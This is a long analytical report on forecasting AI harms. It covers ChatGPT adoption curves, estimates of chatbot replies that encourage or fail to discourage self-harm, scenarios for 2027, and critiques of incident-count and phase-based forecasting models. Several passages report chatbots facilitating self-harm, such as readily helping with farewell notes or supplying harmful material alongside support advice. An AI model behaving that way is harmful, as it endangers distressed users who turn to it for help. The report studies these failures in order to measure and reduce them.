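TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives about 400 million weekly users for February 2025 and 900 million for February 2026. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 700 million for August 2025. A logistic curve fitted to these three figures levels off at about 1.02 billion weekly users.

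This curve comes close for August 2026 but is far too low by the end of September. It gives 983 million users for August, the month in which ChatGPT passed a billion. By the end of September ChatGPT had 1.2 billion, about 180 million above the curve's upper limit. The previous 200 million users had taken roughly ten months to add, and the latest 200 million took about two. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an OpenAI product manager confirming that the 1.2 billion refers to ChatGPT. Some of the jump may come from students returning in September, an effect that neither equation includes.

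The fit was also sensitive to the August 2025 figure. A figure of 650 million would have implied a ceiling of 1.3 billion, while 750 million would have implied a ceiling of 940 million.

One explanation is that there was never a fixed ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve tends to underestimate the ceiling because each new AI capability attracts people who had no use for the last one. It proposes adding up several S-curves, each starting before the previous one is finished. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) describes a company that offered 1,200 employees an AI tool for analysing documents and redesigned it twice in 18 months. Use dipped and recovered, and a model with two components fitted it far better than a Bass or logistic curve. This evidence comes from one company, and a model with more components nearly always fits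 past data better. A forecaster can't learn from that fit how many people the next redesign will attract. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more as data arrived.

The number of people online limits how much exposure can grow. Around six billion people are online, so ChatGPT's user base of 1.2 billion can increase at most fivefold. A twentyfold rise in harm from ChatGPT would therefore have to come mostly from heavier use or a higher harm rate. For a young companion app with a million users, the limit is too high to be useful.

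Other companies' figures are harder to use because companies count users differently. Google's Gemini app took about 41 months to reach a billion monthly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million users, while the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Adding Gemini's users to ChatGPT's would also count many people twice.

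### How published forecasts turned out

OpenAI had better data on its own growth than anyone else, but it still missed its user target. It had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and reached that number more than seven months late. A target isn't quite a forecast, though, since companies often set ambitious targets.

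Outside forecasters instead predicted too little growth. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) projected in April 2025 that ChatGPT could reach a billion users in two to four years, but it took 16 months. EMARKETER's *GenAI User Forecast 2025* (2025) predicted that 51% of US internet users would use generative AI by 2029, or about 156 million people if nine in ten Americans are online. But a later EMARKETER forecast, *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, already puts monthly users at 153 million in 2026. EMARKETER expects growth in weekly users to fall from 33% in 2026 to 8% in 2027, so it has raised its predicted plateau but still expects one soon.

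The best forecast so far is of business adoption. In July 2025, *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, on the share of US businesses that pay for AI. It put the share at almost 40% and projected about 80% by 2028. The share stalled that November, and Ramp asked in *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) whether the bubble was popping. TechInformed reported that the share had reached 56% by July 2026. If the odds of a business paying for AI keep growing at the same rate, the share will reach 80% in spring 2028, close to the projection.

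This fit had an advantage because a share can't exceed 100%. The fit describes Ramp's data better than it describes American business. *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's March estimate of 50.4% with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp has since changed its method, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so later figures may not be comparable.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of curve. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine years of a McKinsey survey of companies and gets a growth rate (k) of 0.25 per year, but assumes 0.85 for AI agents. Adoption takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is about 18 years at the first rate and 5 at the second. A fit to the share of US job advertisements that mention AI puts the curve's midpoint in 2030.

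### Why users are not exposure

Even a perfect forecast of user numbers could give a poor forecast of exposure, because each user may also start using the product more. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) measures both kinds of growth in households whose web browsing was tracked. ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The share of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold, and sessions per household that used it grew about 1.3-fold. Counting only the households that used it would have missed about a third of the rise in sessions.

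Exposure could also keep growing for months after the last new user joined, because existing users become more active. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. Message use also varies by setting. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) gives about 26 messages per weekly user on consumer ChatGPT, 34 at Virginia Tech and 49 at Cedarville University.

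A weekly user may open ChatGPT just once a week to check a recipe. Evans argues in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* that counting daily users is a better test of whether a product has become a habit. In March 2025 ChatGPT had about 160 million daily users, by Epoch AI's figures, and about 500 million weekly users.

For harms that develop through long conversations, hours of use are probably a better measure of exposure than the number of users. Suppose ten million office workers each use a chatbot for five minutes a day, and one million people each spend two hours a day with a companion app. The office workers account for about 830,000 hours a day and the companion users for two million. An adoption curve for chatbots as a whole would mostly reflect the office workers, because there are ten times as many of them.

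Surveys suggest that people use AI mostly for information and practical help. In a poll described in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had looked up information, 32% had asked for help with writing, 30% had asked for advice and only 16% had used it for self-expression. None of these categories measures companionship, so the poll can't show how many people are exposed to the risks of using AI as a companion.

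Small changes in a survey question can also change the estimated number of users. About 57% of respondents in the poll said they had used at least one AI tool in the past week. In a related survey that November, which asked how often people used AI, only 39% chose once or twice a week or more. Respondents may remember more of their AI use when they see a list of products, or they may have had an unusually busy week.

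The total can also hide what is happening in the group most at risk. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 82.7% of students at one US college used generative AI by autumn 2024, and cites a figure of 45% for Americans aged 18 to 64 at about the same time. New users could raise exposure among those students by at most about a fifth, while exposure among all adults could still double. A harm that mainly affects students might therefore level off years before the national adoption curve does.

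An overall adoption curve could overstate exposure to a harm that mainly affects older people, since only 34% of respondents aged 65 and over in Epoch AI's poll had used AI in the past week. Published data on teenagers are especially thin, and OpenAI's analysis excludes everyone under 18. Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans showed that people at raised risk of psychosis can be much heavier users than their share of the user count suggests.

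Users of the same product may be using different models. According to Epoch AI, about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, and most of the others used free models such as GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, exposure to that model in ChatGPT ended while the number of ChatGPT users kept rising. If a harm comes from one model's behaviour, the analyst needs to count the months people spent using that model, which companies rarely publish. This missing data also affects projections of how many users are in distress, which multiply a rate measured on one model by a later number of users.

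### Victims who never use the tool

The people harmed by faked sexual images are usually not the people who made them. If ten pupils in a school of 1,000 use an app that removes clothes from photos, and each makes images of five classmates, there could be as many as 50 victims, but a survey of AI use would count only the ten users. Almost every pupil has had photos online for years, so the number of potential victims hardly changes as the app spreads. The number of actual victims depends on how many people make images, how many each one makes, and how often they target the same people, so it can keep rising after the app stops gaining users.

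Many of these tools are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Nobody then knows how many people use them, and analysts have to rely on proxies such as downloads. Downloads are a poor proxy even for an ordinary app, because people replace their phones, delete apps and install them again. People downloaded ChatGPT's app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, according to Epoch AI, but ChatGPT had only about 800 million weekly users at the end of that period.

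Download counts for an open model can understate or overstate the number of people exposed. One person may download the model once and run a website that thousands of others use, while an automated system may download the same file every night. Copies also circulate privately. If the original site removes the model, downloads there fall to zero, but anyone with a copy can keep using it.

Measures of online attention, such as stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, have similar problems. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the number of posts in Reddit's main ChatGPT forum did not increase as it gained subscribers. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) uses public engagement with 12 open language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as a proxy for demand. Its forecasts cover five or ten days, which is much too short to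 judge whether a harm will become widespread.

A proxy such as download counts can show how fast use is growing if its ratio to real use stays constant. Suppose a survey finds 50,000 people using an open image tool in a year when it has 200,000 downloads, which is four downloads per user. If downloads rise to 800,000 the next year, the same ratio implies 200,000 users. But if a second survey finds only 80,000, the ratio has risen to ten downloads per user, and most of the apparent growth came from something other than new users.

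## How are exposure and harm rates combined into a forecast?

An analyst forecasts harm by multiplying the number of users by a harm rate. Enough public data exist to attempt this for chatbots and self-harm, but the calculation depends heavily on one percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025.

### OpenAI's figure of 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The announcement also estimates 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one of these groups.

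OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can alter the figures considerably. Its detection system also produces some false alarms, because a stricter one would miss too many real cases. Suppose 0.10% of users show the signs, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of those would be false alarms.

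No company seems to have published a comparable figure since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new figure for the share of users in distress. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of OpenAI's first report on teenagers, reports that their average daily use is under 15 minutes but doesn't give the share in distress either. Google had not released this figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

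Figures for other kinds of emotional use can't fill the gap. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports that 3% to 70% of AI users use it for mental health, and settled on 27%. Using 27% in place of 0.15% would multiply the exposure estimate by 180. A study summarised by epocrates proposes that companies separately report crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and general emotional use. OpenAI's 0.15% belongs to the first category.

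### From a weekly share to a yearly estimate

Mengesha and colleagues begin with the question template mentioned earlier, which they call SORT after its four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

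They then rank the available evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is an authoritative source that counts the quantity directly. Tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the evidence is tier 4 and the analyst gives no estimate. The self-harm estimate is tier 2 for both harm and exposure, and they rate their confidence in it as medium.

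The calculation is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{bad responses} = \text{weekly users} \times \text{share in distress} \times \text{weeks} \times \text{failure share}$$

The failure share is the proportion of relevant conversations that get a bad response, so it serves as the harm rate. To estimate weekly US users, Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's worldwide total, assumed 18% of its users were American, and used web traffic shares to scale up the result to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure throughout.

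If growth was steady, the US average for 2024 was about 53 million weekly users. Multiplying by 0.15% and 52 weeks gives the 4 million relevant conversations reported for that year. Strictly, these are user-weeks, each representing one user who shows signs of distress in one week. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide every night for a month adds about four to the total, the same as four people who each do so once.

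The estimate used a failure share of 60% through July 2025, while GPT-4o was the default model, then 20% for August and September and 8% for the rest of the year, after OpenAI had introduced and updated GPT-5. Splitting 2025 at these model changes, and again assuming steady growth in users, accounts for the year's totals of 12 million relevant conversations and 4 million bad responses.

| Part of 2025 | Relevant user-weeks | Failure share | Bad responses | Bad responses per month |
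|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million | 460,000 |
| August and September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million | 250,000 |
| October to December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million | 120,000 |

The 2.4 million bad responses estimated for 2024 average 200,000 a month, so by the end of 2025 the estimated harm was lower than a year earlier, even though the annual total had risen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, because the end of 2025 is a much better starting point than the year's average.

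### The four trajectories

To classify a harm, Mengesha and colleagues compare the trend in exposure with the trend in the harm rate.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring in case safeguards fail | Escalating: respond urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: further measures may be unnecessary | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

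Self-harm conversations are classified as mitigating because exposure tripled while the failure share fell from 60% to 33%. The label describes the rate, so it can apply even when the number of people harmed is growing, as it is here. It also doesn't measure how large the harm is, and a concentrating harm that affects a million people could deserve more of an official's attention than an escalating one that affects fifty.

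Since all four estimates are uncertain, Mengesha and colleagues also simulated the classification. They gave each estimate an uncertainty factor, where a factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for both harm figures and 1.5 for both exposure figures, then drew many random sets of values and classified each set. A set is unclassifiable if its trend is flat, meaning less than about 5% in either direction.

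Mengesha and colleagues report 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, after adjusting the shares of random draws in each category with a penalty for doubt about the direction of each trend. With the published inputs, about 82% of draws come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as unclassifiable. Exposure almost certainly rose, so the penalty depends on the harm rate. They subtract the 14% from the 82%, which leaves about 68% to divide between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions. The other 32% becomes unclassifiable.

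The result is also sensitive to the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, the mitigating figure would fall to about 39% and nearly half the total would be unclassifiable. The method gives a clearer result where a public agency counts the harm directly. Recorded crashes involving self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. With an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts, Mengesha and colleagues' classifier gives a mitigating figure of 91%.

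For self-harm, the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure share. If their user numbers are 30% too high, harm and exposure are both 30% too high, and the error cancels out of the harm rate. So the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on the failure shares.

### How often do chatbots respond badly?

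The failure shares come from OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations. OpenAI chose examples likely to produce bad responses, so that its models would still have room to improve, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The true failure share in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

A single model's results vary greatly from test to test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* contains a second self-harm test of the same two versions of GPT-5, and Anthropic has published three kinds of test for its Claude models.

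| Model | Test | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Hard conversations about self-harm and suicide | 23% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Separate test of self-harm intent | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | A single message showing clear risk | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Conversations with several exchanges | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Continuing a real conversation that had already gone wrong | 64% |

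None of these tests is obviously the right one for a forecast. Single-message tests are too easy, because the cases that reach court often involve months of conversation. The last test is artificially hard, because the conversation already contains an older model's bad replies, presented as the tested model's own, and the tested model has to stop responding that way.

Real conversations would be better evidence, but the published ones come from an unusual group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chats from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, including 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The failure rate is about 44% under Mengesha and colleagues' definition, which includes failing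 to discourage self-harm, but about 10% if only encouragement and facilitation count.

The trend is also uncertain. OpenAI estimates that bad responses about self-harm fell by 65% in real use as it introduced the updated GPT-5 and other safeguards. This is close to the drop from 20% to 8% that Mengesha and colleagues assume for late 2025. They also assume a drop from 60% under GPT-4o to 8%, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other results. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on difficult conversations. If the updated GPT-5's failure share was 8%, GPT-4o's would have been about 17%, well below the assumed 60%.

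If GPT-4o's failure share was 17% instead of 60%, bad responses would have risen from about 0.7 million in 2024 to 1.75 million in 2025, and the failure share would have fallen only from 17% to 14%. Both estimates of GPT-4o's failure share come from hard test conversations, so neither is reliable, but most of the improvement implied by the 60% estimate disappears under the 17% estimate.

### One company's rate for every chatbot

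The assumption that ChatGPT's figures apply to all chatbots matters more now that ChatGPT's share of use has fallen from around 80% to 60%. If ChatGPT has 60% of users and the share in distress on other services is three times as high, the overall figure is 0.27% instead of 0.15%. If the share on other services is a third as high, the overall figure is 0.11%. Companion apps could plausibly have the higher rate. Character.AI, the largest of them, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and its characters tend to validate what users tell them.

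The estimate of 243 million weekly US users is also too high as a count of people. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, cites a Pew survey in which around 50% of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, or about 140 million people. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice in Mengesha and colleagues' total, and web traffic measures users imperfectly. Double counting matters less for conversations, because each service can give its own bad response, but reporting the result as a number of people would exaggerate it.

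### Distress, injury and help

The 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's announcement showed signs of distress, but the figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT harmed them. Mengesha and colleagues separate the two by counting distress as exposure and bad responses as harm, but a bad response is not itself an injury. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* notes that no risk assessment is good at predicting who will go on to attempt suicide or injure themselves. The 4 million bad responses in 2025 would imply 4,000 injuries if one in 1,000 contributed to an injury, but four if one in a million did. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which exceeds the factor of 100 that Mengesha and colleagues set as a limit, so by their rule an analyst should decline to forecast injuries from these data.

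OpenAI's figure also lacks a comparison with people who don't use chatbots. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. The share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show them every week, to 7.8%, if they are different users each week. The survey's 5% falls within this range, and it covers serious thoughts as well as plans. So we can't tell from the weekly 0.15% whether ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people, let alone whether ChatGPT affects them.

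A better comparison would be with what distressed users would have done without a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. They had mostly turned to AI because they saw drawbacks in telling another person, not because care was unavailable. Some of them might otherwise have told nobody. Respondents who had considered suicide in the past year were also more likely to report that a chatbot had facilitated harm, so the people who could benefit most from using a chatbot may also be at the greatest risk from it.

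Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice* reports that about 13% of young Americans use AI for this purpose, and 92.7% of those who do find the advice helpful. Anthropic analyzed real conversations and found that people seeking advice or company from Claude usually expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. Neither result is specific to suicidal users, and someone can feel better after a chat that reinforced a dangerous belief.

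Still, leaving out the suicide attempts that acceptable responses prevent could reverse the conclusion. The 2025 estimate implies about 8 million acceptable responses and 4 million bad ones. With those numbers, the net effect is harmful if a bad response is more than twice as likely to cause an attempt as an acceptable one is to prevent one. If 8% of responses were bad, a bad response would have to be more than 11 times as likely. Nobody has measured either effect, and Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would need to estimate the net harm.

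### A projection for 2027

A forecast can project the number of bad responses, defined as in the 2024 and 2025 estimates. Repeating the 1.7-fold growth between those years would give almost 12 million in 2027. Even with 400 million weekly US users, that would require a failure share of about 37%, more than four times the 8% assumed for the end of 2025. Projecting users and the failure share separately, starting from their levels at the end of 2025, gives much lower numbers.

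Recent evidence on the failure share is mixed. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes when a user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies recommended support but also supplied the harmful material. Whether such a reply counts as a failure depends on the grader, so the measured failure share could fall even if models keep giving these replies.

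OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't give the starting rate. If 60% of responses were safe before, 90% would be safe after, and failures would fall from 40% to 10%. If 40% were safe before, failures would fall only from 60% to 40%.

Other tests suggest that progress could stall. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in most of the chatbots, unless they had been told to expect teenage users. A similar rise in failures involving suicide would take their share from 8% to around 20%. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for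 Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections got worse after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disputes the institute's tests of alerts to parents because many of the tests may have finished before the alerts were active.

The user numbers below still count a person once for each service they use, so they can exceed the US population. If American use had grown since December 2025 as fast as ChatGPT's worldwide total, the count would now be about 343 million. US growth has probably been slower, because half of adults already use chatbots. The scenarios assume an average of 250, 320 or 400 million weekly users in 2027 and keep the share in distress at 0.15%.

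| Scenario for 2027 | Weekly US users | Failure share | Bad responses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use levels off and safeguards improve | 250 million | 3% | 0.6 million | 0.15–2.3 million |
| Use grows and safeguards stay as in late 2025 | 320 million | 8% | 2.0 million | 0.5–8 million |
| Use grows quickly and safeguards weaken | 400 million | 20% | 6.2 million | 1.6–24 million |

The ranges use Mengesha and colleagues' kind of uncertainty factor. It is 1.5 for users, as in their exposure estimates, 2 for the share in distress and 3 for the failure share. The last two are judgements based on the disagreements above. If the errors are independent, the factor for the product is

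$$u = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 3.9$$

so each range runs from about a quarter of the central figure to about four times it. These are 95% ranges only if the scenario's assumptions and the chosen factors are right.

The middle scenario is the most reasonable starting point because the evidence since 2025 includes both improvements and setbacks. It assumes twice as many relevant conversations as in 2025 but half as many bad responses. About one user in 8,000 would receive a bad response in a typical week, far too few to measure with an ordinary survey about the past week. Changing one input at a time in this scenario shows which input matters most.

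| Input changed | Low value | High value | Bad responses in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users | 250 million | 400 million | 1.6–2.5 million |
| Share in distress | 0.075% | 0.30% | 1.0–4.0 million |
| Failure share | 3% | 20% | 0.7–5.0 million |

The failure share affects the forecast most, and user growth affects it least. With 320 million users, the 2027 total will exceed the 4 million estimated for 2025 only if the failure share is above about 16%. But if GPT-4o's failure share was 17% rather than 60%, the 2025 total was only 1.75 million, and the 2027 total would exceed it with a failure share above 7%. Harm would then rise in the middle scenario instead of falling. An error in the 0.15% figure wouldn't affect this comparison if the true value was the same in both years.

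A company could remove much of this uncertainty by grading a random sample of real conversations in which users showed signs of suicidal intent. With 1,000 conversations and a true failure share of 8%, sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way, and the overall uncertainty factor would fall from 3.9 to about 2.3. Deciding what counts as a failure would be harder, because a larger sample would not settle disagreements among graders. The clinicians who graded OpenAI's test responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

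## Can statistical models or expert panels tell which AI harms will grow?

Most AI harms lack the kind of data used for the self-harm projection. For instance, no company publishes the share of its image generator's users who make fake nudes of classmates. Forecasters can instead extend the trend in recorded incidents or ask experts what they expect. Researchers have tried both with the AI Incident Database, but they have not yet shown that either method can identify which harms will grow.

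### A forecast of incident totals

In November 2025, the winning team in an AI forecasting hackathon predicted that the AI Incident Database would contain about 1,900 incidents for the year 2030, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counting separate events. In simplified form, the model is

$$\ln(\text{expected incidents}) = a + bt + c \, \max(0,\, t - 2021)$$

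where t is the year. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, the expected count grows by the same percentage every year. The last term lets growth speed up after 2021, when the database began to fill faster. A second model divides each year's total among seven types of risk.

The central forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. In the team's data, the count also grew by 44% between 2023 and 2024, from 149 to 215. Simply repeating that growth for six years gives just over 1,900 incidents in 2030.

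The team's headline claimed that incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030. It got these figures by dividing the ends of the interval by 215, which it described as the count for 2025. But 215 was the count for 2024. Dividing by 302, the model's estimate for 2025, gives a roughly 4- to 8-fold increase.

To test the model, the team predicted each of three past years using only data from earlier years. It compared the results with a simple baseline, which scaled up the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

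| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for the baseline, but its whole advantage comes from 2024. The baseline came closer in the other two years. The team also used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. It chose 2021 as the turning point after seeing the surge that followed, and it used past counts as they stood in 2025, after years of late additions.

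The prediction intervals are weaker evidence still, because the team adjusted their width using the same three years. A narrower setting missed the 2023 count, so the team widened the intervals until they contained all three outcomes. Even without this tuning, three hits wouldn't prove much, because intervals that contain the outcome only 63% of the time will contain three in a row a quarter of the time. All three tests were also of forecasts made one year ahead, whereas the 2030 forecast was made five years ahead.

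The interval for 2030 covers only average growth of 33% to 53% a year from the starting total of 302. If growth slowed to 25%, the total would be about 920, well below the interval. The team acknowledges that growth should level off once AI has spread everywhere, but its model has no ceiling. The model's rules also stop the total and each type of risk from falling from one forecast year to the next, so a rising forecast is no evidence that a decline is unlikely.

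### Which types of risk grow fastest?

The team reported that malicious use, misinformation and system safety failures were growing fastest and recommended that policymakers focus on them, but its own figures don't quite support this.

| Type of risk | Recorded in 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Growth, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 83 | 76 | 691 | 9.1-fold |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 | 6.5-fold |
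| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 30 | 190 | 6.3-fold |
| System safety and failures | 40 | 42 | 206 | 4.9-fold |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | 181 | 4.9-fold |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | 123 | 4.1-fold |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4 | 20 | 82 | 4.1-fold |

System safety failures are among the three largest categories in 2030, but they grow more slowly than the total. Harms from human–computer interaction, which include overreliance on chatbots and unhealthy relationships with them, grow faster, so the headline would mislead an official worried about chatbots.

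The forecasts for small categories are doubtful for another reason. The database contained five socioeconomic and environmental incidents for 2023 and four for 2024, yet the model forecasts 20 for 2025. Most of this jump probably comes from a part of the method that pulls all seven categories towards equal shares and stops any share from falling too low.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies incidents from the same database, found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. These trends fit the table better than they fit the headline, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the hackathon team trained its model on the same project's labels. A language model assigns those labels, and according to the initiative's *How is AI harming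 us?*, researchers have spot-checked them but not completed a systematic validation.

### How the forecast compares with later counts

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, 20% above the forecast of 302, but the two figures cover different sets of incidents. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 233 incidents and the hackathon team counted 215. Late additions can't explain the difference, because *Responsible AI* (2025) already gave 233 months before the hackathon. The team matched incidents to risk labels and may have dropped those without one. If its data missed the same proportion in 2025, the comparable count would be about 334, or 11% above the forecast.

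Even that error is large for a 2025 forecast made in November 2025. The team scaled up data from part of the year to a full year. Booth reports that by October the database already had more incidents for 2025 than for all of 2024.

The 2025 count has also kept growing. Of the first 122 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 37 concern events from 2025. Adding them to Stanford HAI's figure brings the 2025 total to about 400. The hackathon team didn't set a date for checking its forecast, so the error depends partly on when someone checks it.

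The model predicts 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database issued about 467 new incident numbers between the start of February and mid-November, but many were for incidents from earlier years. Of those 122 entries, about 60% of the ones with a date were from 2026. If that share held for the whole period, the database would contain roughly 280 incidents for 2026 so far. The forecast could turn out to be close, since the rest of the year and many late additions are still to come.

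If the hackathon team's forecast for 2030 turns out to be close, that would mostly show that the team had predicted the growth of one database, the AI Incident Database. By Atherton's count, that database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, and about twice as many in the three and a half months to mid-November 2026. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. That pace is about 3,900 a year, twice what the team expects the AI Incident Database to record in 2030.

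Recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. The count grew by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, so recorded incidents per user may well have fallen. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) nevertheless interprets the rise since 2023 as a sign that safety checks are falling behind deployment.

### The six-phase model

Abraham and colleagues classify the stage a harm has reached instead of predicting a total, much as health agencies classify the stages of an epidemic. They intend each stage to suggest a policy response, from simple monitoring for a rare harm to mandatory reporting and audits for one that is spreading.

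| Phase | Rule for assigning a month to it |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Low risk, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Rising from a higher level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | High risk, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Middling risk, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Low risk, not rising |

"Endemic" means a harm persists at a fairly steady level. The model measures a harm's risk relative to its own average over the whole period, and its trend over three months. A harm that affects ten people a month can therefore be in the same phase as one that affects ten thousand, so the phase doesn't show whether a harm has reached population scale.

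The model would make forecasts by estimating the probability of moving from each phase to the others. In one hypothetical example, a rare harm has a 65% chance of staying rare in the next period and a 30% chance of entering rapid expansion. If those chances stayed the same, the harm would have a 42% chance of staying rare for two periods in a row.

Abraham and colleagues use several statistical methods to find changes in the data. One, called PELT, divides a series into segments and looks for the division with the lowest cost:

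$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{segments}} \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{segment}})^2 + \rho \times \text{number of breaks}$$

The first part measures how far each month is from its segment's average. The penalty ρ discourages unnecessary breaks. Suppose the monthly values are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. Without a break, the average is 2 and the score is 6. A break in the middle fits the data perfectly, so the score is ρ. The algorithm picks the lower score, so it inserts the break if ρ is 3 but not if it is 7. For self-driving cars, the researchers chose a penalty partly because the resulting breaks matched known events, so the match is not evidence that the method works.

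Abraham and colleagues also fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a harm moves between unseen states, each with its own typical number of incidents. They used six states to match the six phases. But the database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, so the counts had only five values, and each fitted state came to represent a single count. They acknowledge that these data don't suit the model.

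### The test on self-driving cars

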